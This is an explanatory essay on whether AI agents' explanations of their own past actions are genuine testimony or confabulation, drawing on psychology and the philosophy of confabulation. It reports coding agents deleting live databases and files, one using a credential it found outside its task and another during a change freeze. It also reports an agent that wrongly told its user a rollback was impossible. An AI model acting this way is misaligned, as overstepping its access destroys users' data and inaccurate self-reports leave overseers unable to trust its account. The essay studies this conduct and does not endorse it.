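# Self-explanations built from records of past behavior: testimony or rationalization

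## What happens when an AI agent is asked why it acted

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, for example by searching files, running commands or calling outside services. Users often ask an agent afterwards why it did something, and its answer usually rests on a record of what it did, such as the text of the session so far or a log of its commands. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied the same situation in people, who also explain their past acts with the help of memory, notes and what others tell them. The dispute is about whether such an explanation reports the considerations that led to the act or is a new story, plausible and perhaps sincere, that fits the record.

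### Two deleted databases

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, its live database was deleted by Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X the next day by the founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch and set out to delete a storage volume. It found the access key it needed in a file unrelated to the job. Crane's team had created that key to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The agent sent a single command to Railway, the cloud provider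 that held the data, and nine seconds later the volume was gone. The backups stored in it seemed to be gone too.

Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The outlet had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

Before that, Crane had asked the agent why it did it. He printed the reply in full and called it a confession. Anyone with the log could check some of its sentences. In these, the agent lists steps it skipped, such as reading Railway's documentation, and quotes a rule from its instructions against destructive git commands (git is software that keeps the versions of code). Crane wrote that the rules in the reply were consistent with Cursor's published instructions and with his own project's. Other sentences describe what led up to the command.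 The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only", and added, "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch". The rest is self-reproach, including the reply's best-known line, "I violated every principle I was given".

Crane treated all of it as equally good evidence: "This is the agent on the record, in writing." But his post includes no text from before the deletion in which the agent makes the guess, so readers cannot tell whether the agent made it before running the command or first made it in the reply. Crane gives the same motive in his own narrative, also with quotation marks around "fix", and does not say whether he took it from the log or from the agent's answer.

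Press coverage interpreted the reply in two ways, both consistent with its wording. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) said that the agent "did not hallucinate" and had given a detailed analysis of its errors. The article also says the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources", a detail absent from Crane's post that gives the agent a second motive besides the one in the confession. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* interpreted the reply as servility, the habit of an "obsequious" chatbot carried over into a coding tool.

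An earlier case shows how wrong such an answer can be. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze Lemkin had imposed on changes. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorization and had panicked in response to empty queries. It also told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. In posts reprinted by LatestLY (2025), Lemkin first relayed that a rollback was "impossible in this case" and then reported that "the rollback did work". The Stack (2025) pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback as reverting database changes.

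Lemkin could discover that the agent was wrong about the rollback by trying one, but he had no similar way to test its claim that it had panicked. The PocketOS agent was more accurate on the points a reader could check, but the rules it quoted were in the text it was working from, so quoting them correctly is poor evidence that it also described its guess correctly. Agents have continued to give explanations of this kind. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire* reported that Claude had deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and had attributed this to "my own carelessness". Baude recovered the files from Dropbox. In the published accounts of these incidents, the agents' descriptions of their states of mind as guessing, panic or carelessness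 appear only after the damage.

### How an agent produces its answer

A language model is a mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this for each token of the reply.

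In each round, the model works from a text called its context, and the context window is the limit on that text's length. A coding agent's context begins with the toolmaker's instructions and the rules of the user's project, followed by the user's requests and whatever the model has written since. The PocketOS deletion was a single tool call, which is a command the model writes in an agreed format. The surrounding software runs each such command, saves it and its result to a log, and pastes the result into the context.

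When the user asks "why did you do that?", the question goes at the end of the context like any other message, and the same loop runs. The model computes likely next tokens for a text in which a database has just disappeared and the owner wants to know why. It has no separate procedure for looking up the reason for an earlier act. Companies train their chat models to be polite and helpful, so an apology followed by a list of errors is a likely continuation.

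The answer can still be true. It can draw on the rules, the command and any reasoning that the model wrote before acting, all of which are in the context. The software may also keep intermediate values that the model computed for the earlier tokens. It is hard to determine whether these values give the model anything that an outside reader of the same text lacks, and much of the argument about machine self-explanation depends on this question.

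A new session starts from the same weights as the last one but with a fresh context. The model has nothing from the earlier session except what a person or software puts back, such as a saved conversation, a summary, or a note in a file. According to the Replit guide, a rollback also reverts the "AI conversation context", so an agent questioned after a rollback would have had no trace of the deletion to consult.

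The agent asked to explain an action may not be the one that took it. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that Cursor, by then owned by SpaceX, became Grok Build on 30 November 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Grok Build, il nuovo nome di Cursor* (2026), the new terminal version adds memory between sessions and can resume sessions begun in Claude Code or Codex, rival tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. A user could therefore reopen a session in which one company's model deleted a file and ask another company's model why. The second model would find the deletion recorded in its context as the agent's action, and it could easily answer "I decided to".

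*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports an experiment in which six language models judged authors' ages from their writing, then were told the truth and asked to explain their reasoning. Across 603 sessions, only 4 explanations attributed the error to the text or the setup. One model began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. The researchers conclude that their evidence favors treating such explanations as "a genre of plausible text generation" rather than as reports of how a model reached its judgment.

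The counts support the word "genre" well. They are weaker evidence for the other half of the claim, because a formulaic apology can still name the right cause. A model that writes that it took enthusiasm for sport as a sign of youth may have done so. The explanations also could not have improved later judgments in this design, because nothing carried over between sessions. The researchers acknowledge this and propose giving the model a second try within the same session to see whether its diagnosis changes what it does.

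### Records and reasons

A record is anything that preserves past behavior in a form someone can read later, such as a diary, a recording, an action log or a memory note. A transcript is the full text the model received and produced in a session. Every kind of record leaves something out, and some transcripts omit the model's reasoning.

Suppose a woman finds her diary from twelve years ago. One entry reads, "Dana got the promotion. Handed in my notice this afternoon." Her son asks her why she quit. Suppose she actually quit because she believed the firm was about to close her office. That belief supplied her motivating reason, the consideration for which she acted, even if the firm had no such plan. Suppose also that the firm had been underpaying her for years, which she learned only later. The underpayment was a justifying reason because it counted in favor of leaving, but it could not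 have motivated her because she didn't know about it. Often the same consideration is both a motivating and a justifying reason.

The entry doesn't include the woman's reason for leaving. If she remembers that afternoon, she can tell her son that the promotion had nothing to do with it. If she has forgotten, she may read the two sentences, infer that she left out of disappointment, and sincerely tell him so. Psychologists use the term confabulation for a sincere but ill-grounded answer given by someone without access to the true one.

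Her son's question is also ambiguous, because someone who asks "why did you do that?" may want a cause, a motivating reason or a justification.

Someone who asks why an agent acted may want the cause, and much of that may lie outside the agent. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's account of the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab explains that Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours while its API carried them out at once, and that the key had the widest access available. Some social media users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes his reply, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The model's training and the random sampling of each token are also causes. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API, which it could do without knowing the agent's reasons.

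Researchers can look for causes without asking the agent anything. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent's action back to the events and particular sentences in its history that drove it. In Anthropic's CHIVE pipeline, an investigating agent edits the prompt that led to some behavior and measures 30 responses to each edit, to see which changes matter. Investigators that also had tools for reading the model's internal activations predicted the results of these experiments no better than investigators that only read the transcript. But models that Anthropic trained to predict how such edits would change their own behavior also did so in settings outside their training, which suggests that models can be taught some skill at identifying what causes their behavior.

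Asking for the motivating reason is asking what the agent took to count in favor of deleting the volume. Abdelwahab is confident that people know their reasons ("A human running a CLI command knows why they're running it", a CLI command being one typed into a terminal). He wavers about the agent. He writes that it decided deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something else, which credits it with a reason, but in the next sentence he seems to withdraw that credit by calling it a next-word predictor doing what next-word predictors do. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how easy it can be to credit an agent with a reason. If an agent pushes past a limit on its authority, an observer can write that success mattered more to it than the limit. Had it stopped, the observer could have written that it understood the limit and chose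 to respect it. Each story sounds right once the outcome is known, so its plausibility is not evidence that it is true.

Someone who asks for a justification wants to know what can be said for the act, and this is mostly what the agent addresses in the PocketOS reply. Apart from mentioning its guess and its wish to fix a mismatch, it lists what it should have done and concludes that nothing excused the deletion. That conclusion may well be correct, but someone could also have reached it by comparing Crane's rules with the command log, without knowing why the agent acted.

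### Testimony or rationalization

Testimony about reasons is telling someone what one's motivating reasons were, on a basis that traces back to those reasons. The woman who remembers the afternoon she quit gives her son testimony when she tells him why. Rationalization is an account, made after the act, of reasons that would make it sensible, whether or not they produced it. The distinction depends on how she arrived at her answer, so if she has forgotten and works from the diary entry, her explanation that she was disappointed is rationalization even if it is true.

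An agent that reads its own transcript and writes "I guessed" may be closer to the woman who remembers or to the woman who has forgotten, depending on what the transcript contains. If the PocketOS agent had written, just before its command, that the volume belonged to staging and was safe to delete, a later reply that repeated this would draw on something written before the act, and there would be a case for calling it testimony. If the transcript held only the command and its result, "I guessed" might be an inference that any competent programmer could have drawn from the same lines, and wording it in the first person would add nothing.

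Whether an agent's explanations are testimony or rationalization matters for how people hold it to account. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) lists both answerability and keeping appropriate logs among the norms of accountability, as if each contributed something of its own. If agents' answers are testimony, that is right, and a person investigating an incident should question the agent as well as read the log. If they are rationalization, questioning the agent yields a readable summary of the log with some guesses mixed in, and the investigator needs a way to tell the two apart.

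## Confabulation and how it differs from lying, error and rationalization

The woman who has forgotten why she quit and infers a reason from her diary is confabulating in a wide sense, but the term first had a narrower medical meaning. *Introduction* (Hirstein, 2009), the opening chapter of a collection on confabulation, traces the technical term to the German neurologists Bonhoeffer, Pick and Wernicke. In the early 1900s they applied it to the false memories of patients with an amnesia later named after Korsakoff. These patients could not remember the day before, but when a doctor asked about it they described things that had happened long ago or had never happened. A man who had retired twenty years earlier might say he had been at the office. Researchers who study such patients agree that they are not deliberately lying, although most have a motive to lie, since they would like to seem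 healthy.

Over the twentieth century clinicians extended the term to patients with no obvious memory disorder. Some people with a paralyzed arm deny the paralysis and blame arthritis when the arm fails to move. People with Anton's syndrome are at least partly blind but insist that they can see, and try to answer questions about what is in front of them. To cover such cases, Max Coltheart and Martha Turner described confabulation as "providing an answer to an unanswerable question". In their fuller version, quoted by Bortolotti (2017) in *Stranger than Fiction*, someone confabulates if she does not know the answer to a question or has no access to it, answers anyway instead of admitting ignorance, and does not intend to deceive. The question is typically why she did or believes something. The definition does not require illness, and Bortolotti applies it to healthy people's everyday explanations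 of their choices.

### What is wrong with a confabulated answer

On the traditional view, a confabulated answer must be false. Hirstein's counterexample is a Korsakoff patient who has given the wrong day of the week four times in a row. Asked a fifth time, he says "Tuesday", which happens to be correct. He had no better basis for this answer than for the other four, so it would be arbitrary to call him a confabulator only on the first four occasions. Hirstein also considers the psychologist Moscovitch's phrase "honest lying", which suggests that a confabulation is any false claim made without intent to deceive. That definition would include every honest mistake, as well as jokes and stories.

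Hirstein locates the fault in the basis for an answer rather than in the answer itself. On his definition, Jan confabulates that p exactly when she claims that p, believes it and is confident of it, her thought is ill-grounded, and she does not know this but should. She should know it in the sense that her brain's checks on its memories and perceptions would have stopped the claim if they had been working. Hirstein needs these checks because a gap in memory alone does not cause confabulation. Patients with damage to the hippocampus but intact frontal lobes freely admit that they cannot remember.

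For Coltheart and Turner, the fault is that the speaker fills a gap in her knowledge. Their definition and Hirstein's give the same result in most clinical cases but differ elsewhere. Suppose a quiz contestant doesn't know the capital of Mongolia and says "Darkhan?" without much hope. She satisfies Coltheart and Turner's wording because she has answered a question whose answer she doesn't know, with no wish to deceive, but few people would say that she confabulated. Hirstein excludes her because she isn't confident. His definition fits healthy people less well. If a shopper picks an item because of its position on the table and has no idea that position affects choices, she couldn't discover this by checking her own thoughts, and it is hard to see why she *should* know that her explanation is ill-grounded. Bortolotti therefore requires only that people be ignorant of some key causes of their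 choice and make an ill-grounded claim about those causes. Earlier, *'Faultless' ignorance* (Bortolotti and Cox, 2009) had found that none of the existing epistemic definitions gives sufficient conditions for confabulation.

Bortolotti prefers ill-groundedness to falsehood as the mark of confabulation because, as the Tuesday case suggests, someone without the relevant evidence can be right by accident. Her own example shows this only in part. Freya chooses a nightgown because it is on her right but says she chose it because it is softer. The nightgown is in fact softer, but her explanation of the choice is still false. The woman with the diary is a complete example if she really did quit out of disappointment, because she would have given her son the same answer if she had left over a quarrel or an illness.

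### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

Psychologists rarely know the true reason for someone's act well enough to show that an explanation of it is wrong. In a famous trial with a split-brain patient, the experimenters knew the reason because they had supplied it themselves.

Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of the brain. Each hemisphere receives visual input from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at and controls the fingers of the opposite hand. In most people only the left hemisphere can produce speech. Researchers can show a picture to only one hemisphere by flashing it to one side for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move to it.

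In "The Split Brain Revisited" (*Scientific American*, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes an experiment he and Joseph LeDoux ran with this technique almost twenty years earlier. They showed a bird's foot to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowstorm to the right, and had the patient point to related pictures. The right hand correctly pointed to a chicken and the left hand to a shovel. When they asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel, the patient answered at once that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

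The picture of the snowstorm had guided the left hand, but the speaking hemisphere had not seen it. That hemisphere had seen the bird's foot, the chicken and a hand on a shovel, and the answer fits all of them. A bystander who had seen the same things could also have given the chicken shed explanation.

*A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study* describes a similar result with P.S., an unusual patient who could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. When the experimenters flashed the command "stand up" to his right hemisphere, he stood. When asked why, he said, "Oh, I needed to stretch." The researchers explained this using Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. They reasoned that a person who finds his body doing something he did not start feels a stressful mismatch, and that a reason for the movement relieves it.

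Gazzaniga hypothesized that a mechanism in the left hemisphere, which he called the "interpreter", produces such explanations. He holds that it constantly looks for order and reasons, even where there are none. Two further results fit this idea. In memory tests with split-brain patients, the left hemisphere reports many things that were not part of the experience, while the right hemisphere is much more accurate. In another test, people guess whether a light will appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. It appears at the top on 80 percent of trials, in random order. Most people look for a pattern and are right 68 percent of the time, the same score as guessing "top" at random on 80 percent of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). The right hemisphere, like a rat, comes to guess "top" every time and is right on 80 percent of trials.

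These findings rest on very few people. According to Discover's *The last of the split brain patients*, "a dozen or so" patients have taken part in countless studies. Gazzaniga writes that his first three cases were unusual, because most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language. Experimenters could therefore give written commands like "stand up" to only a few patients.

de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, add that surgeons cut different connections in different patients, and that the separation is less complete than textbooks suggest. Split-brain patients can report, even in speech, that something appeared and where, anywhere in the visual field. When patients in early studies said they had seen nothing on the left, they may have meant that they could not name it. De Haan and colleagues think the evidence cannot yet settle whether such a patient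 has one conscious mind or two. If there is only one, it is misleading to describe the chicken-shed answer as one mind explaining the act of another. The answer is still a confabulation, because most patients cannot pass the identity of a picture from one side to the other, and without the snowstorm the patient could not have given the right reason. Whether people with intact brains explain themselves in the same way is a separate question, which needs experiments on them, such as Nisbett and Wilson's study of shoppers choosing stockings.

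### Lies, mistakes, rationalizations and bullshit

Unlike a liar, a confabulator believes what he says, but a listener may not be able to tell the difference. Bortolotti describes Henry, a man with memory loss from frontal brain damage, who says correctly that he has four children but wrongly that he has been married for four months, when it has been thirty years. When someone asks how he can already have four children, he says, falsely, that they are adopted. This answer protects his claim about the marriage, as a liar's cover story would, and it would be a lie if he remembered the thirty years. Bortolotti treats it as sincere because Henry has no reliable memories to consult and is looking for a hypothesis that fits the few facts he still has.

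Honest error differs from confabulation because a speaker can be mistaken about the world and still explain her own choice accurately. Bortolotti imagines Sylvia, who has to choose among four identical pairs of stockings, mistakenly sees the right-hand pair as the brightest, and picks it for that reason. When she says "because it was the brightest", her belief about the stockings is false but her explanation is accurate. Roberto gives the same answer, but he chose the pair because of its position, so he confabulates. A transcript of their answers would not show who had made an honest error and who had confabulated. Bortolotti also points out that position may have caused Sylvia's impression of brightness, in which case she knows her reason but not what caused it.

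Rationalization overlaps with confabulation. The patient's remark about the chicken shed was both, since it was ill-grounded and made the pointing look sensible. The retired man's year-end inventory was confabulation without rationalization, because he wasn't giving reasons for anything. Bortolotti's example of Swati is harder. Swati also chose the right-hand pair because of its position, but she takes "why did you choose it?" as a request to justify the choice, and says that the pair is the brightest. She has rationalized, but she has not confabulated a motive, because she made no claim about what moved her. Her answer is still defective, since the stockings are identical and so brightness cannot justify preferring one pair. Bortolotti adds that the reasons that move a rational person should at least partly match the reasons that person considers good, and Swati's do not.

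Harry Frankfurt's analysis made "bullshit" a technical term in philosophy. In his account, a liar cares what the truth is because he wants to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether his statements are true and hides that indifference. A patient with Anton's syndrome, who is blind but believes he can see, may confidently state how many fingers a doctor is holding up. He can look like a bullshitter because he has no basis for the number, but he is trying to report what he thinks he sees, whereas a bullshitter would only be trying to get through the examination.

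### Which word fits a language model

People often call chatbots' false statements hallucinations. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, object that a hallucination is a perceptual experience without a stimulus, and there is no evidence that chatbots have perceptual experiences. Producing a sentence is also closer to acting than to perceiving. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American, adds that the word suggests a normally reliable faculty has failed, as when Macbeth sees a dagger. But a language model predicts the next token in the same way whether the resulting sentence is true or false.

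The technology writer Benj Edwards proposed "confabulation" instead, arguing that a model fills blanks with plausible words and has no wish to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry reject this term too. They argue that it has too many meanings, and that in its memory sense it applies only to beings that can seem to remember events from their own lives. They add that people confabulate to make sense of experiences that matter to them, and that chatbots give no sign of doing this.

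Using one definition consistently answers the complaint that the term has many meanings. The objection about memory is strong against Edwards, who was discussing factual errors, because a chatbot that invents a court case has not been asked about its past. The objection is weaker when a user asks an agent why it deleted a volume an hour ago, because that question is about an earlier event in the same session, and Coltheart and Turner's definition does not mention remembering. Their definition also does not say that confabulation has a purpose.

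Hicks and colleagues, whose view Pantsar and Fabry also reject, favor the term "bullshit". They distinguish hard bullshit, where the speaker means to mislead the audience about what he is up to, from soft bullshit, where he has no such intention, and conclude that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. The Scientific American article makes the same case and stresses that a chatbot is "bullshitting even when it says true things". Hirstein takes a similar view of the patient who correctly said "Tuesday". Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, apply the word to what chatbots write about their own conduct. They argue that a chatbot produces apologies by echoing what people say and is probably not the kind of agent that can apologize. Their account would cover most of the self-reproach in the PocketOS reply.

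The term "bullshit" fits chatbots poorly because Frankfurt's bullshitter has an aim and conceals his indifference to the truth, whereas the Scientific American article says that chatbots "cannot care". Soft bullshit does not require concealment, only that a statement be produced without regard to its truth, which is close to ill-groundedness without belief. The article's claim that nothing in the process checks the output against the world also fits a plain chatbot better than a coding agent, which reads the results of its own commands.

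Sincerity is the hardest condition for confabulation to apply to a model. Hirstein requires that the speaker believe her claim and feel confident of it, so applying this condition to a model assumes that the model has beliefs. Coltheart and Turner require only that the speaker not intend to deceive. Anything without intentions meets that requirement, so it does little to identify a confabulating model.

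Only one of the kinds of unavailability that Bortolotti describes applies easily to a model, the kind in which it lacks access to the information. If an experimenter pastes a transcript without the model's reasoning into a new session, that reasoning is unavailable there, although the same weights might lead the model to the same consideration again. Bortolotti also counts information as unavailable to a manager who has attended a workshop on hiring bias but does not accept that she is biased because she thinks of herself as fair. Applying this to a model would mean assuming that it has a self-image to protect.

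Identifying gap-filling requires no assumption about beliefs, because it is visible in the text. The reply gives a specific reason where the record contains none, instead of saying that the record does not show one. Ill-groundedness can also be tested by changing the real cause and checking whether the explanation changes with it. If Gazzaniga had shown the right hemisphere a vegetable garden instead of a snowstorm, the left hand might well have chosen the shovel again, and the patient could have given the same answer about the chicken shed.

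If confabulation doesn't require sincerity, a model confabulates when it gives a specific reason but has no information available about the real one. By that standard, the PocketOS agent could have been confabulating when it said it had guessed, even if it really had guessed.

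## Whether people know why they chose

The split-brain patient could not explain the shovel correctly because surgeons had cut the connection needed to do so. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, argued that a shopper with an intact brain often cannot say why she chose a particular pair of stockings either, though most people assume she can. People who distrust self-explanation still cite the paper.

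Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know things about themselves that others don't. On their account, a person knows her own history, what she is attending to and what she currently senses, and she knows more than an observer does about her emotions, evaluations and plans. These are mental contents. They claimed that she cannot observe her mental processes, the operations that lead from a stimulus to a response such as a judgment or a choice. For example, a man asked for his mother's maiden name thinks of it at once but usually can't say how. One acquaintance of theirs said he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was also his mother's maiden name. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that he had reported only an intermediate result and still couldn't say how he had reached it.

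People nevertheless answer "why did you do that?" fluently. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that they do so by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they mostly share with others in their culture. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there has probably asked herself why people in general enjoy parties. She may have used private information only to check quickly that nobody she strongly disliked was there. Such answers are often right because the shared theories are often right. Nisbett and Wilson object to the basis of the answers, as Hirstein does with confabulation.

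### Stockings, detergent and a swinging cord

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, after trying without success to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes. They suggested that people may have carried over a habit of shopping around, which favors whatever they see last.

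In another study, 81 students memorized a list of word pairs, including "ocean-moon", and later did a word association task in which they had to name, for example, a detergent. The researchers expected "ocean-moon" to make "Tide" a more likely answer. All eight such pairs had the expected effect, on average doubling the frequency of the target word from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third agreed that the words had probably affected them. To check whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence on each target word by their estimate of the number influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 percent,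 so for some words far more students claimed an influence than the pairs had probably affected.

They also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Subjects had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When subjects had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion as he wandered around the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier had shown some subjects a useless hint beforehand, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint and denied that the moving cord had helped. Even the people who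 correctly named the moving cord may therefore have been choosing a plausible cause.

People also sometimes reported influences that had no apparent effect. Some viewers watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55 percent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of people who watched without the noise.

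Nisbett and Wilson said that they had largely picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports, which makes it hard to accuse them of rigging the results. But cases chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often people misexplain their choices in ordinary life.

### Outsiders who give the same answers

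If people could look up the causes of their judgments, they should explain those judgments better than people who never made them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having subjects read the file of a woman applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. They varied five factors: whether the file said she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether subjects expected to meet her. Subjects judged her on four qualities, then rated how much each factor had influenced each judgment. Observers who never saw the file rated how much knowing such facts about someone would influence their judgments.

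The researchers measured each factor's true effect by subtracting the average judgment of subjects without it from the average judgment of subjects with it. They then correlated the average reports with these effects. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation near 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgment | Subjects' reports and observers' predictions | Subjects' reports and true effects |
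|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Subjects accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, a trait for which the culture has clear rules about what should count. Observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between their predictions and the true effects. On the other three judgments, both groups were wrong in similar ways. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that psychologists should treat a correct report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has just a general description of the situation.

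The psychologist Daryl Bem reasoned similarly. His self-perception theory holds that people often infer their own attitudes and feelings as an observer would, from their behavior and its circumstances. Bem wrote that if subjects' reports do not differ from observers', there is no need to assume that subjects draw on "a fount of privileged knowledge".

An experiment by Valins and Ray shows the sort of inference he had in mind. People with a fear of snakes looked at slides of snakes and at slides of the word "shock", which came with an electric shock, while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up for the shock slides but not for the snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sounds were noise. They had apparently concluded from their "heartbeat" that snakes didn't frighten them much. But when the researchers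 asked how frightened of snakes they were, their answers didn't reflect that conclusion.

Bem's theory differs slightly from Nisbett and Wilson's. In Bem's, a person explains her choices using evidence of what she has done, while in Nisbett and Wilson's she could give much the same answer without that evidence, by knowing what usually motivates people. The woman with the diary relies on both her past behavior and this general knowledge when she infers why she resigned.

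### Objections to the 1977 studies

In a 1978 reply, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined a mental process and that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. The Bellows study compared group averages, although the question is what each individual knows. If a third of the readers knew exactly what had influenced them and the rest repeated a common belief about first impressions, the average report would mostly follow the common belief and hide the accurate reports. Each correlation also depends on only five points, one for each factor. The stocking study has a similar weakness because each shopper chose only once. Even with no position effect, about 13 of the 52 would have picked the rightmost pair, and no one can tell which shoppers those were.

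Smith and Miller reanalyzed the Bellows data and reported clear evidence that subjects had some access to their mental processes. One reply is that each subject knew her own ratings and the observers did not. A subject who had rated the applicant highly could infer that the credentials must have helped. Her report would then match her judgment for the reason Bem gave, without any introspection. To rule this out, researchers would have to show the observers the subject's judgments.

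Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, objected to using agreement with observers as evidence against introspection, because two people can reach the same answer in different ways. A driver who stops at a red light knows why she stopped, and her passenger can work it out, but that doesn't mean the driver was guessing. Nisbett and Wilson could answer that the driver's correct explanation isn't evidence of introspection either if the passenger does equally well, so equal accuracy leaves the question open. Adair and Spinner also argued that the results reflect demand characteristics, the cues from which subjects guess what an experimenter wants to hear. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that this might have affected some of their studies, and that shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish.

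Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of self-reports depends on when and how researchers ask. In their view, people can accurately report what they are attending to during a task, or have just attended to, because it is still in short-term memory. When asked about something they never noticed or have since forgotten, they have to infer an answer. The shoppers had presumably never thought about the order of the stockings, so asking about it invited inference. Nisbett and Wilson usually asked within minutes or seconds, so delay alone can't account for their results. But they admitted that they had not interrupted people mid-judgment, warned them to watch their own thinking or coached them in introspection, and so had not shown that people could never be accurate.

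Nisbett and Wilson doubted reports of *why* people think or do something much more than reports of *what* they are thinking. Many skeptics forget this, as Kane, Smeekens and colleagues point out in *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* (2021), but researchers who collect reports of momentary experience have built on it. In a method Russell Hurlburt developed, an earpiece beeps at unpredictable moments and the wearer notes what she was experiencing just before the beep, leaving out causes. Studies of mind-wandering interrupt people in a similar way, and the reports correlate with pupil dilation and brain activity, which people cannot observe in themselves. Such reports can still include causal guesses. In one study, people reported more mind-wandering just after they had made an obvious error, possibly in part because it would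 explain the error.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated an experiment in which researchers secretly swapped the item a person had chosen and people failed to notice 79.6 percent of the time. People often gave reasons for the swapped choice, and Johansson et al. (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, found that such reasons differed very little from reasons for real choices. When an expert interviewer first guided people through a description of their choice, they detected 80 percent of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of their decision processes but can gain access to them through specific mental acts. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, explain that such interviews are based on the idea that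 a person's report may mislead if others take it as a complete and objective account of her cognitive processes.

The detection rate supports a narrower conclusion, about whether people remember which item they chose. Someone has to remember this to notice a swap, and describing the choice in detail should help her remember it whether or not the description reveals why she chose it. In Nisbett and Wilson's terms, the item is mental content, which they distinguish from the process that led to the choice.

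### Whether a cause competes with a reason

The philosopher Constantine Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, accepts that position influenced the shoppers but denies that this makes their answers wrong. Position can lead a shopper to see the last pair as smoother, and she can then choose it because she thinks it smoother. Smoothness is then her motivating reason, which Sandis calls an "agential reason", and position explains how she came to have it. Calling position her "real" reason would confuse what explains a choice with the chooser's own reason. Sandis compares this to saying that a cow that died of BSE had BSE as its reason for dying.

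Sandis's other example is Professor Moody, who believes he grades essays on merit, although his moods affect what he notices. In a bad mood, he finds a reference to Julio Iglesias pedestrian, but in a good mood he might have found it imaginative. According to Sandis, the mood explains why the reference struck Moody as pedestrian, but he lowered the grade because it was pedestrian.

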